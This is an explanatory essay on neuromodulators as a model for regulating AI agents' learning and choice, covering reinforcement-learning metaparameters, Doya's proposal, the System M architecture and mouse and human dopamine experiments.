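# Neuromodulation as a model for regulating AI agents above the policy level

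## What does it mean to regulate an agent above its policy?

Neuromodulators are chemicals that small groups of neurons release over large parts of the brain, where they change how readily other neurons fire and how readily the connections between them strengthen or weaken. The best known are dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine and norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline). None of them specifies a movement or a choice. For example, when norepinephrine rises in a rat that faces two levers, it alters the circuits that produce the choice without singling out either lever.

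Since the late 1990s, computational neuroscientists have compared neuromodulators to the settings of a learning machine: how fast it learns, how far ahead it looks, and how often it tries something new. Engineers who build artificial agents must choose the same settings, mostly by hand and before the agent starts work. The comparison suggests that an agent could adjust its own settings while it runs.

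An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, such as a rat, a robot or a language model that operates software. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In artificial agents, this rule is usually a trained neural network. A regulator works above the policy in the sense that it changes how the policy learns or acts but doesn't choose actions itself. Similarly, a car's sport mode makes the accelerator respond more sharply but doesn't steer the car.

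### Small sources, wide reach

Ordinary signalling between neurons is local. One cell releases a transmitter across a narrow gap, the synapse, and directly influences one partner. *Exploring Neuromodulation for Dynamic Learning* (Daram, Yanguas-Gil and Kudithipudi, 2020) contrasts this with neuromodulators, which come from a small group of neurons, diffuse through large areas and affect many cells. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* (Avery and Krichmar, 2017) puts the source groups at thousands of neurons in a rodent and tens of thousands in a human. Most dopamine comes from two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, serotonin from the raphe nuclei of the brainstem, and norepinephrine from a brainstem nucleus called the locus coeruleus. Much of the cortex's acetylcholine comes from the basal forebrain.

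A chemical's effect on a cell depends on the receptor, the protein on the cell that binds it. Most receptors for neuromodulators start a chain of reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel at once, so the effect can last from a fraction of a second to several minutes. Dopamine has two main families of receptor, D1 and D2. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, D1 receptors raise the activity of the cells that carry them and D2 receptors lower it, so the effect of more dopamine depends on which cells receive it.

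A neuromodulator's effect also depends on the timing of its release. Phasic release is a brief burst or dip, and tonic release is the slowly changing background level. Avery and Krichmar report that in the striatum, bursts of dopamine mainly activate D1 receptors, while a raised background level is thought to act through D2 receptors. The pattern appears to be reversed in the prefrontal cortex. They add that bursts also affect striatal cells with D2 receptors, so the division is only approximate.

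*Neuromodulation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, defines neuromodulators as transmitters that regulate "the excitability and plasticity" of other neural elements. Excitability is how readily a neuron fires, which affects what the animal does now, while plasticity is how readily connections change, which affects what it will do later.

Cortisol belongs to a different class because it is a hormone. The adrenal glands, above the kidneys, release it into the blood after a chain of signals that begins in the brain. It reaches nearly every organ and produces much of its effect by entering cells and changing which genes they express, which takes many minutes to hours. Its level also rises and falls with the time of day. A dopamine burst can signal that a single outcome was better than predicted, but cortisol is too slow for that. If it regulates choice, it does so more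 as a lasting background condition than as a signal about the most recent event.

### The quantities a regulator can adjust

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward by trial and error. *Modulators of decision making* (Doya, 2008) divides a decision into four steps: recognise the situation, evaluate the options, select one, and re-evaluate it based on what happened. A few metaparameters, which engineers usually call hyperparameters, govern the last three steps. These numbers control learning or choice as a whole, whereas a network's many weights store what it has learned.

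**Value and the discount factor.** The value V of a situation is the total reward the agent expects from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E means the expected, or average, value, r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps away is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. When γ is 0.5, it is worth about 0.3. An agent choosing between that reward and an immediate reward of 4 would therefore wait if its γ were 0.9 and take the 4 if its γ were 0.5. The preference switches at a γ of about 0.83.

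*Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, gives a rule of thumb that an agent should look ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. That is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Looking further ahead makes learning harder. With a steady reward of 1 per step, values at γ = 0.99 climb towards 100, so each individual reward is small by comparison. A shorter horizon also makes sense in an unpredictable world, because forecasts of distant reward are then mostly noise.

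**Reward prediction error.** After each step the agent can compare what it got with what it had predicted:

δ = r + γV′ − V

V is the value of the situation the rat left, r is the reward it received, and V′ is the value of the situation it reached. Suppose the rat leaves a situation worth 5, receives a reward of 2, and reaches a situation worth 6. With γ at 0.9, δ = 2 + (0.9 × 6) − 5 = 2.4, so the outcome was better than predicted. If δ were zero, the rat would still have received its reward but would have had nothing to learn from it.

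**Learning rate.** The agent then moves its old estimate by a fraction α of the error:

V ← V + αδ

The estimate in the example rises from 5 to 5.24 when α is 0.1 and to 6.2 when α is 0.5. A learner with a constant α effectively averages over roughly its last 1/α outcomes, which is about ten outcomes at 0.1 and two at 0.5. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* explains that a low α suits noisy but otherwise static surroundings, while a high α suits fast-changing ones. If the surroundings never change, it is best to let α fall as 1/t, where t is the number of outcomes so far, because this gives every past outcome equal weight.

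Two kinds of uncertainty therefore have opposite effects on the learning rate. Expected uncertainty is known noise in outcomes, and it should lower the rate so that the learner does not adjust to noise. Unexpected uncertainty is evidence that the world has changed, and it should raise the rate because old estimates become unreliable. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with London's weather. Day-to-day variation around the seasonal average is expected, while a run of temperatures that no season explains is unexpected.

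**Temperature.** An agent that always takes the option it currently rates highest never finds out whether it has misjudged the others. A common remedy is softmax choice, in which the probability of an option rises with its estimated value Q:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ)

The sum runs over all the options, and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the agent chooses the option it values most more often. Options worth 1.0 and 0.5 get 62% and 38% of choices at β = 1, and 92% and 8% at β = 5. Only the product of β and the gap in value matters, so multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 5. An experimenter who sees an animal choose more consistently cannot tell from that alone whether β rose or the rewards came to seem larger to the animal.

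**Risk.** The simplest rule for risk scores each option by its mean reward minus a penalty for spread:

score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 12. The gamble has a mean of 6 and a variance of 36, so it scores 6 − 36λ, and the agent prefers the sure 5 when λ exceeds 1/36, about 0.028. The same rule sets a risk threshold, the variance at which the agent turns an option down. At λ = 0.05, the agent accepts at most 20 units of variance for one extra unit of mean reward, so it refuses the gamble, but at λ = 0.02 the limit is 50 and it accepts.

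Penalising variance is only one way to make an agent cautious, and a crude one, since it counts unexpected windfalls as heavily as losses. In Doya's review, the felt worth of a reward r is r/(r + Q), so each extra unit of reward adds less than the one before. Q now stands for the reward at which felt worth reaches half its maximum. An agent that chooses by average felt worth, with no penalty on variance, prefers the sure 5 whenever Q is below 30. Risk-taking also differs from randomness. A risk-tolerant agent at low temperature picks the gamble nearly every time, whereas a high-temperature agent picks it only sometimes, because it sometimes picks every option.

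### Doya's proposal

The idea that neuromodulators set these quantities came from a problem in robotics. Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, observed that most learning robots worked only in the laboratory, because a human expert had to tune their settings by trial and error for each task. Even the most primitive animals adjust to unfamiliar surroundings without such help, so brains must have some way of adjusting their own learning settings (metalearning). The widely projecting neuromodulator systems looked like a candidate. Doya set out the full scheme in 2002 in *Metalearning and Neuromodulation*, which became the founding statement of the field.

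| Quantity | Symbol | Neuromodulator in Doya's 2002 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | δ | Dopamine |
| Discount factor | γ | Serotonin |
| Inverse temperature (randomness of choice) | β | Norepinephrine |
| Learning rate | α | Acetylcholine |

Much of the idea's appeal is that a learning algorithm has a few numbers that apply everywhere at once, and the brain similarly has a few chemicals that it broadcasts nearly everywhere. This similarity is a reason to test the idea, but it isn't evidence that the idea is true. The evidence for the four rows was also unequal from the start. Recordings from dopamine neurons had already shown firing that resembled δ, and Doya extended the scheme from there to the other three chemicals. Risk has no row, although the 2008 review connects norepinephrine with risk-taking as well as exploration.

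The proposal is best read as a set of testable hypotheses. If serotonin sets the discount factor γ, an animal with low serotonin should give up sooner on delayed rewards. If acetylcholine sets the learning rate α, blocking it should slow the updating of estimates without affecting patience. Lee and colleagues, who build on the scheme, call it potentially too simple. Avery and Krichmar cite later models that assign the learning rate to serotonin or norepinephrine instead.

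### Teaching, tuning and acting

The table does not show that these signals act in three different ways, which determine what an engineer can borrow. A signal may teach, as δ does by supplying the error that corrects an estimate. It may set how learning proceeds, as α does by scaling each correction. Or it may change action directly, as β does by making the next choice more or less random without changing any estimate.

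Developers usually fix a trained model's weights when they release it. In an agent frozen this way, the update V ← V + αδ no longer runs, so changing the prediction error or the learning rate has no effect on behaviour. The softmax equation still runs at every choice. Raising β from 1 to 5 immediately increases how often the agent chooses the better of the two options above, from 62% to 92%, without any learning. Of the three jobs, only changing action directly can work on a frozen policy.

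Whether changing the discount factor γ or the risk penalty λ after training affects an agent's behavior depends on how the agent is built. If the agent stored its values during training, those values already incorporate γ, and changing it afterwards does nothing. An agent that plans by working out the consequences of its options each time it chooses will respond to a new γ, because it uses γ in that calculation. Changing λ at run time works only if the agent still has an estimate of the spread of outcomes, not just their average.

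Brains may use the direct route too. A neuron's *gain* is how strongly its output responds to its input, and several neuromodulators change it. *Gain modulation of actions selection without synaptic relearning* (2025) simulates a network in which different branches of activity lead to different goals, and punishment lowers the gain of the neurons that were active when it arrived. With no change to its connections, the network activated certain patterns on the punished branch in 11% of trials after a 10% cut in gain, and in 1% after a 50% cut. After a 66% cut, the branch became inactive. In a second simulation, *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (2024), an agent learned to reach food at eight locations by modulating gain while its synapses stayed fixed. Its precision was close to that of a standard algorithm that changes weights, and it did worse with the modulation switched off. Both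 results come from models, so they show that such a mechanism can work, but not how much animals rely on it.

The word "frozen" in the second simulation needs a qualification, because a network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, one whose activity carries over from each step to the next, on many versions of a choice task with varying reward probabilities. As OIST's chapter recounts, the trained network then adapted to new probabilities with its weights fixed, because its ongoing activity kept track of which option had been yielding rewards. Large language models do something comparable when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt. A frozen network can therefore still learn from reward if it receives the reward as an input and earlier training has prepared it to use that input. Any learning rate it has is then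 implicit in its weights, so a regulator has no separate number to adjust.

### System M

Current AI systems usually have frozen policies. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026) that models "once deployed, learn essentially nothing", and that human specialists carry out any further training from outside. The paper proposes moving that work into the agent. System A builds a model of the world by observing it. System B learns from the results of its actions. System M (for meta-control) directs the other two systems and a memory of past episodes.

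Dupoux and colleagues compare System M to the control plane of a computer network, which determines where traffic goes without processing its contents. Its inputs are low-dimensional signals rather than raw images, and they come in three kinds: epistemic signals such as prediction error, confidence and novelty; detectors for things that matter to the species, such as a direct gaze or a looming object; and somatic signals from the body, such as energy level or pain. Its outputs are "meta-actions" rather than motor commands. These meta-actions connect or disconnect the components, switch each between learning and use, supply targets or internal rewards, and start the replay of memories. During sleep, for example, System M shuts off the senses and muscles while learning continues on stored experience.

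Several entries in the paper's catalogue of animal signals seem to describe the behavioural effects of neuromodulation. Pain interrupts every goal-directed plan and switches control to reactive behaviour. Mild stress is associated with exploration and mental simulation, while severe stress is associated with habit and exploitation of what is already known. However, System M mostly makes discrete switches, whereas the chemicals in Doya's account adjust settings over a continuous range.

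Systems A and B learn throughout the agent's life, while System M stays fixed as "an evolutionarily fixed transition table". M is fixed because the three systems depend on one another to get started. System A needs the data that action generates, System B needs System A's perceptions to act efficiently, and System M needs well-calibrated error and uncertainty signals from both before it can direct either. The proposed solution is two nested loops. In the inner loop, one agent lives out its life, with A and B learning under an unchanging M. In the outer loop, a process modelled on evolution scores whole lives and adjusts the starting design of all three systems. The outer loop may need millions of lives, since each counts as a single data point. The paper presents the architecture as a blueprint, without an implementation.

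Their paper discusses safety separately. An agent that directs its own learning is harder to keep to its intended objectives, and they suggest that people may need ways to audit, intervene in or constrain System M. A fixed table would presumably be easier to audit than one that keeps changing, but they don't give this as a reason for fixing it.

Others would let the controller learn. *Metacognitive control* is a mind's monitoring and steering of its own thinking, and *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation, argues that artificial systems should be able to learn it. With feedback and repetition, strategies that at first need heavy computation would become routines that need little, leaving deliberation for hard or novel cases. Dupoux and colleagues concede that a hardwired controller may seem extreme, given that people acquire learning strategies at school, but reply that a fixed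 System M can still support learning from teachers and from imagination. Their start-up argument is much weaker for an agent whose policy is already trained and frozen. The agent's error and confidence signals have stopped shifting, so a regulator could be fitted to them after training. A fixed regulator would then need another justification, such as predictability.

Two papers already claim to put System M into practice, but for different purposes. *TFGN* (2026), which presents a method for training language models continually without loss of earlier knowledge, uses System M to gate weight updates during training, so it regulates learning and would have no function in a frozen model. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) implements it as a "watcher" that determines when to intervene in a system of software agents. Such a component can affect what agents do without changing any weights.

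### The test of transfer

A theory of what a neuromodulator does transfers to artificial agents if the computation it describes, without the biology, uses an input that engineers can measure in the agent, acts on something they can adjust, and regulates the agent usefully. The theory doesn't have to be true of the brain, so engineers may be able to use one that neuroscientists have abandoned. A well-supported theory may still involve nothing they can measure or adjust in an agent.

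Lee and colleagues use a similar scheme to design learning algorithms. They ask which setting a neuromodulator is thought to control, what quantity the chemical is thought to signal, what an artificial agent could measure in its place, and what formula should turn that measurement into a setting. For the learning rate they arrive at

α = 𝓔 / (𝓔 + 𝓐)

where 𝓔 is the agent's uncertainty from limited or outdated knowledge, and 𝓐 is the noise that would remain however much it learned. One way to measure 𝓔 is to train several copies of the agent and see how far their estimates disagree. If 𝓔 is 1 and 𝓐 is 3, the learning rate is 0.25; if a change in the world drives 𝓔 up to 9, it rises to 0.75. Acetylcholine suggested the formula, but no acetylcholine remains in it.

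The same exercise is harder for serotonin and norepinephrine. Lee and colleagues leave serotonin out of their scheme because there is too little agreement on what its level signals, so although the discount factor can be adjusted, nobody can say with confidence what should adjust it. For norepinephrine, the accounts disagree on whether more of it raises or lowers β. Doya linked more norepinephrine with a higher β, based on the phasic bursts that accompany focused, exploitative behaviour. Lee and colleagues use the tonic level, which rises in distractible, exploratory states, so their formula lowers β as 𝓔 grows.

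A fair test of whether regulation is useful compares the regulated agent with the same agent running on the best fixed setting its designers could have found in advance, since beating a badly chosen setting proves little. The result will also vary with the agent. An account that treats neuromodulation as control of the learning rate may pass for a robot that is still in training but fail for a frozen language model, which can measure its own uncertainty but has no weight update for the learning rate to scale.

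## Does dopamine teach, set the speed of learning, or set the appetite for risk?

There are worked-out theories of how dopamine could do each of a regulator's three jobs: teaching, tuning learning and changing action. Dopamine could do all three in different places or over different timescales, especially as dopamine neurons vary. But the theories predict different effects when dopamine rises at a particular moment, and experimenters can now test these predictions by triggering a rise at a chosen time.

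### A cue that comes to predict juice

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, 1997) compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons with the reward prediction error δ. In the basic experiment, a monkey sees a light and shortly afterwards receives a drop of juice. Before the monkey has learned the connection, the neurons fire a burst when the juice arrives. After learning, they fire at the light and hardly respond to the juice. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, firing drops below its resting level at about the time the juice was due.

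The formula for δ produces the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1, V is the learned value of the light, and the delay is short enough to ignore discounting. The monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so the value just before the light is 0. On the first trial V is also 0, so the error is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice. With a learning rate of 0.2, V rises to 0.2, so on the second trial the error is 0.2 at the light and 0.8 at the juice. After ten trials V is 0.89, and the error is 0.89 at the light and 0.11 at the juice. If no juice comes, the error when it was due is −0.89.

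The drop after missing juice is the most informative part of the match, because a signal that only registered reward would stay at its resting level when nothing arrived. Later researchers measured dopamine release directly and switched dopamine neurons on and off with light (optogenetics). *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* cites both kinds of experiment as support for the prediction-error account.

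### Learning backwards from the reward

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a rival account in 2022. In the standard theory, an animal learns forwards, by predicting what follows the light. In theirs, it learns backwards. When something important happens, it searches its memory for what came before. They named the model ANCCR, for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

Suppose that in one hour a tone sounds 20 times and juice arrives 10 times, always just after a tone. Looking back from the juice, the animal finds that a tone came first every time, so p(tone | juice) = 1. To know what to expect at the next tone, it needs the reverse probability, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

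p(juice | tone) = p(tone | juice) × p(juice) / p(tone) = 1 × 10/20 = 0.5

In this model, dopamine signals how strongly an event is tied to reward, as cause or effect, and so whether that event's causes are worth learning. As a tone comes to reliably precede juice, it begins to trigger a dopamine response. The model therefore also explains why the burst appears at the cue, so the classic recordings cannot be used to tell the two theories apart.

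A slower signal, the steady climb in dopamine that sometimes occurs as an animal nears a reward, offers a better test. These ramps are hard to explain as prediction error, because a rise that happens every time is predictable and should produce no error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used the backward-looking model to predict when ramps would occur. The model assumes that memory for past events fades faster when events are frequent, and it produces ramps only if memory is short compared with the trial. The researchers played mice an eight-second tone, followed a second later by sugar water. Ramps appeared only when the pitch changed steadily through the tone and the gap between trials averaged 8 seconds rather than 55. They appeared or disappeared within a day of a switch in conditions, and were weaker on trials that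 followed a longer gap.

Those results confirm an earlier prediction of the model, but they don't rule out the alternatives. Other researchers explain ramps as value that rises as the animal gets closer to reward, or as prediction errors that arise because the animal keeps correcting an uncertain estimate of its position. Both explanations now have to account for why the gap between trials matters.

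Qian and colleagues posed the most direct challenge to the idea that animals learn backwards from rewards. They taught mice that a cue predicted reward, then added extra rewards between trials, either unannounced or announced by a second cue. Both kinds of extra reward reduced the share of all rewards that the original cue preceded, so a simple backward-looking learner's response to that cue should weaken equally in both cases. The mice's response weakened more when the extra rewards were unannounced, as one would expect of an animal that predicts forwards.

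*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as partly interchangeable because both preceded the same reward. If so, every announced reward still followed "a cue", which would protect the original association. This is plausible but adds an assumption the original model did not need. An experiment with cues or rewards too different to confuse would test it.

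These experiments often measure learning by how much a mouse licks before the reward arrives. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026), which works within the prediction-error theory, finds that when extra rewards weaken a cue, licking follows the dopamine response more closely than the cue's learned value. If dopamine drives licking directly, a mouse may lick less without having learned anything different.

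### Dopamine as the size of the correction

Even researchers who accept the prediction-error account have needed more than a fixed learning rate. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* (2016) fitted six models to the responses of dopamine neurons during learning. The successful model adjusted its learning rate on every trial and included an extra response to novelty. In that model, dopamine still carries the prediction error, but something else sets the learning rate.

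Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, proposed that dopamine sets the speed of learning. They trained nine thirsty mice with a half-second tone, followed a second later by sweetened water. The water came whatever the mouse did, but a mouse that was ready could collect it sooner. Over hundreds of trials, the mice learned both to prepare during the delay and to react faster when the water arrived.

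The researchers modelled this as a policy that improves directly, without first learning a value for the tone. The error in their model is the difference between how well the mouse collected the water and how well it was on course to do so. Dopamine sets how much the mouse learns from this error, rather than carrying the error itself.

The two possibilities lead to opposite predictions when the error is negative. Suppose a trial goes slightly worse than expected, giving an error of −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the correction is −0.02. If extra dopamine doubles the learning rate, the correction becomes −0.04 and the mouse is less inclined to lick early next time. If extra dopamine instead adds 0.5 to the error, the correction becomes +0.03 and the mouse is more inclined to lick early.

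A mouse that licks before the water arrives is already collecting it about as fast as it can, so any error is usually negative, meaning the outcome is worse than expected. On trials without early licking, errors are usually positive. Coddington and colleagues therefore stimulated dopamine neurons for 0.15 seconds as the water arrived, at a strength that roughly doubled the natural response. Five mice received the stimulation only on trials when they had licked early, and six only on trials when they had not.

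Mice given extra dopamine after licking early ended up licking less than untreated mice, and those given it after failing to lick ended up licking more. A reward signal should have the opposite effect, since a reward normally strengthens whatever behavior came before it. The researchers also simulated dopamine as an error signal and as a simple reinforcer, and each simulation mispredicted the behavior of at least one group.

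They found that the strength of the stimulation also matters. When they paired a flash of light with dopamine stimulation about the size of a natural reward response, the flash evoked no dopamine even after about 750 pairings. It did evoke dopamine when the stimulation was more than five times the natural response. The stronger stimulation also reversed the licking result, so that mice stimulated after early licking now licked more. Many laboratories use stimulation this strong, so part of the optogenetic evidence that dopamine teaches may come from dopamine responses that a brain rarely produces by itself.

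The groups were small, with only four mice in the strong-pulse licking test. The theory also requires some other part of the brain to supply the error, and these experiments did not identify that part. When Coddington and colleagues boosted dopamine at the tone in trained mice, licking on that trial stayed at 2.3 per second, which is some evidence against the idea that dopamine drives licking directly.

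Evidence from people suggests that if dopamine sets the speed of learning, it does so only for some kinds of learning. In *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* (2022), volunteers who took levodopa (L-dopa), a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, learned faster from pain they had avoided but not from pain they had received.

### The same learning from a tenth of the trials

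In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) varied the time between rewards and measured dopamine as mice learned, whereas Coddington and colleagues varied dopamine itself. The mice heard a quarter-second tone and received sugar water about a second later. One group of 19 had 50 trials a day with 60 seconds between them, and another group of 19 had six trials a day with 600 seconds between them. The researchers counted how many trials passed before each mouse began to lick reliably at the tone, then repeated the experiment with other intervals between trials.

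| Gap between trials | Trials needed to learn | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With gaps of 30 to 600 seconds between trials, the total time needed to learn stayed nearly constant at about an hour and a half, although the number of trials varied twentyfold. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, emerging after 36 trials with 60-second gaps and 3.6 trials with 600-second gaps. Mice that learned to fear a tone followed by a shock also needed a third as many pairings when the shocks were three times as far apart. The rule failed with one-hour gaps, where mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the expected 1.3.

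An algorithm with a fixed learning rate per trial cannot produce this table. Suppose that a mouse starts to lick once its estimate reaches 60% of its final value. With a learning rate of 0.01 per trial, this takes about 91 trials, regardless of the time between trials. That is close to what the 60-second mice needed, but with 600-second gaps, 91 trials would take about 15 hours. Matching the 600-second mice requires a learning rate of 0.1, which gives about nine trials.

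The backward-looking model explains why the rate should change in this way. Its version of Bayes' rule combines two kinds of estimate: how often a tone precedes juice, which the animal updates only when juice arrives, and how common tones and juice are overall, which it updates all the time. If the world can change, both estimates should cover the same stretch of the past. The roughly 1/α outcomes that a learner averages over span I/α seconds if rewards arrive every I seconds. Matching that to a fixed window of W seconds gives

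α = I / W

With a window of 6,000 seconds, the learning rate is 0.01 when rewards come every minute and 0.1 when they come every ten minutes, as the example requires. With rewards every hour, it would be 0.6, enough to learn in a single trial. The rule has to fail when rewards are far enough apart, because a learning rate above 1 would overshoot.

Spacing trials further apart changes more than the time between rewards, so Burke and colleagues tested several other possible explanations. Mice with 60-second gaps but only six trials a day learned no faster per trial than those with 50, so neither greater appetite nor extra nights of sleep explained the effect. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after the last trial didn't speed up learning either. Mice on the 600-second schedule still learned in nine trials when the researchers added irrelevant tones every minute or so.

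In another group, the researchers gave mice chocolate milk twice during each ten-minute gap. If the mice had counted every treat, they should have needed about 27 trials to learn. They needed 12, only a few more than the 8.5 expected if they had counted sugar water alone. The learning rate therefore depends mostly on how often the particular reward being learned about arrives.

The theory also predicted that if only half of the tones led to sugar water, mice would learn twice as much from each reward, because rewards would come half as often. The mice learned after 45 rewards instead of about 90. This result counts against a rival theory that is also based on timing. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) treats a cue as informative to the extent that rewards are more frequent during the cue than overall. Omitting half the rewards doesn't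 change that ratio, so the mice should have needed as many rewards as before. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that their result could fit a version of the rival theory in which rewards trigger the learning.

The unreliable schedule also let the researchers measure dopamine when an expected reward failed to arrive. In the juice example, the negative error on missed trials grows in step with the positive error at the cue. In these mice, the dopamine response to the cue emerged after about 25 missed rewards, but the dip in dopamine when a reward was missed did not emerge until about 107. This is hard to reconcile with the standard prediction-error model, though a version that learns how likely a reward is before it learns when the reward will arrive might explain the delay.

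The experiment is much stronger evidence against a fixed rate of learning per trial than against prediction errors as such. The researchers fitted several models to the licking data and compared them with a score that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. A prediction-error model with no special rule for the learning rate scored 445.5, and the backward-looking model scored 347.2. Adding the rule α = I/W to a prediction-error model lowered its score to 352.7. The scores still favour the backward-looking model by about 16 to 1, but most of the improvement over 445.5 came from the rule. The experiment provides little evidence about whether dopamine sets the learning rate, because the researchers recorded dopamine without altering it.

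Another explanation is that mice mentally replay each trial during long gaps and so get extra practice. If so, frequent irrelevant tones should have slowed learning by crowding out some of the useful replay, but they didn't. This objection wouldn't apply if replay favoured rewarded events, but such replay would itself be a way of learning backwards from rewards. The *Publisher Correction* of August 2026 realigns the plots of one example mouse's licking in the 3,600-second group and lists no change to the results.

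These mice learned no more when given ten times as many examples in the same hour and a half. A designer who wanted an algorithm to work the same way would need to give it a clock for each kind of reward, not just a count of trials. The algorithm would learn little from a rapid run of near-identical successes.

### Average reward and the pace of action

In the work described so far, dopamine affects only learning, apart from a hint that it drives licking. In *Tonic Dopamine*, Yael Niv and colleagues (2007) proposed that its slowly changing background level signals the average reward rate, which determines how fast an animal should act. *Tamping Ramping* explains that their model differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. The agent chooses how long to take over an action as well as which action to take, and it tries to maximise reward per unit of time instead of a discounted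 total.

Acting slowly has a price, because the animal could have been earning other rewards in the meantime. If the average reward rate is R̄ and an action takes τ seconds, the loss is R̄τ. Acting quickly costs effort, which the model sets at C/τ. The total is lowest when

τ = √(C / R̄)

If C is 8 and the animal earns 0.5 units of reward per second, it should take 4 seconds. If rewards become four times as plentiful, it should take 2. The same logic applies to every action, including those unrelated to the extra reward, so a single broadcast signal would be well suited to setting their speed.

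The background level of dopamine could come from the bursts. *Safety out of control* points out that prediction errors and rewards have the same average rate. In the juice example, the error moves from the juice to the light as the monkey learns, but the two errors on each trial always add up to 1, the value of the juice. A system that averaged its dopamine bursts would therefore get R̄ without measuring anything else. Other evidence suggests that the brain controls background dopamine partly separately from the bursts, so it may not use this shortcut.

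Drug experiments support the link between dopamine and pace. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a study by Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when recent rewards had been higher, and L-dopa strengthened this relationship. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine neurons, move slowly even when moving faster would earn them more. According to *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales* (2026), they behave as if they underestimated how much reward they lose by being slow.

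*Thorndike's Law 2.0* suggests that dopamine regulates thrift. When food is plentiful, an animal can use energy to explore, and when food is scarce, it should save energy and stick to what it knows. On this reading, dopamine affects which action an animal chooses as well as how quickly it acts.

### Weighing benefits against costs

Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, present a detailed model of how dopamine could change choices. In their model, OpAL*, the striatum's D1 cells store the benefits of each action, G, and its D2 cells store the costs, N. Prediction errors train both:

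G ← G + αGδ

N ← N − αNδ

A better-than-expected outcome raises G and lowers N, and a disappointment does the reverse. Because each change is proportional to the current value of G or N, a run of similar outcomes has a growing effect. Starting from 1 with α at 0.1, two prediction errors of +1 raise G first by 0.10 and then by 0.11. Over time, G gets better at distinguishing among options that are often rewarded, and N among options that seldom are.

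Dopamine enters again at the moment of choice, through a number ρ that is positive when dopamine is high and negative when it is low:

score = β[(1 + ρ)G − (1 − ρ)N]

Suppose an agent chooses between a gamble with large benefits and costs (G = 3, N = 2.5) and a safe option with modest ones (G = 1.5, N = 0.8). With β = 1, the choice depends on dopamine as follows.

| Dopamine state | Score of gamble | Score of safe option | How often the agent gambles |
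|---|---|---|---|
| Low (ρ = −0.5) | −2.25 | −0.45 | 14% |
| Balanced (ρ = 0) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 45% |
| High (ρ = 0.5) | 3.25 | 1.85 | 80% |

The preference flips at a ρ of about 0.06, although the agent has learned nothing new about either option. Changing the temperature could not reverse the preference, because it doesn't change which option has the higher score.

In OpAL*, the agent keeps a running estimate of how often its choices are rewarded. It raises ρ when it is confident that the rate is above half, and lowers ρ when it is confident that the rate is below half. Jaskir and Frank argue that this helps most where rewards are scarce. An ordinary learner that tries the best of several poor options usually gets nothing, lowers its estimate of that option, and switches to a worse one. Low dopamine gives more weight to N, which is better at distinguishing between poor options. In simulations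 with up to six options, OpAL* outperformed two standard algorithms, including one designed to explore uncertain options efficiently, and its lead was largest when rewards were scarce and options numerous. A wrong estimate of the environment makes performance worse, so the agent adjusts ρ only when it is confident.

The best biological evidence for the model comes from Zalocusky and colleagues, who had rats choose between a small guaranteed reward and a gamble with the same average payoff. Stimulating D2 cells during the choice made risk-seeking rats gamble less but did not change the behavior of cautious rats. If the stimulation had only made choices more random, the cautious rats would have gambled more. Jaskir and Frank's model reproduces the main difference between the two groups, although it still predicts a small effect in cautious rats.

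*Many roads to minimizing regret* (Hewson, Jaskir and Frank, 2025) compares OpAL* with a model by Wang and colleagues that gives the same cells different roles. In Wang's model, the two pathways represent the average and the spread of rewards, and dopamine signals novelty. Dopamine in that model encourages an animal to try options because it is unsure about them, whereas in OpAL* dopamine encourages it to try them because rewards are plentiful.

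### L-dopa and gambles

Some Parkinson's patients begin to gamble compulsively when they take dopamine drugs, but healthy volunteers allow a cleaner test of how dopamine affects risk-taking. In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being*, Rutledge and colleagues (2015) gave volunteers L-dopa and asked them to choose between guaranteed outcomes and gambles. Some gambles could only win money, some could only lose it, and some could do either. L-dopa led people to take more of the gambles that could only win money, but not more of the others.

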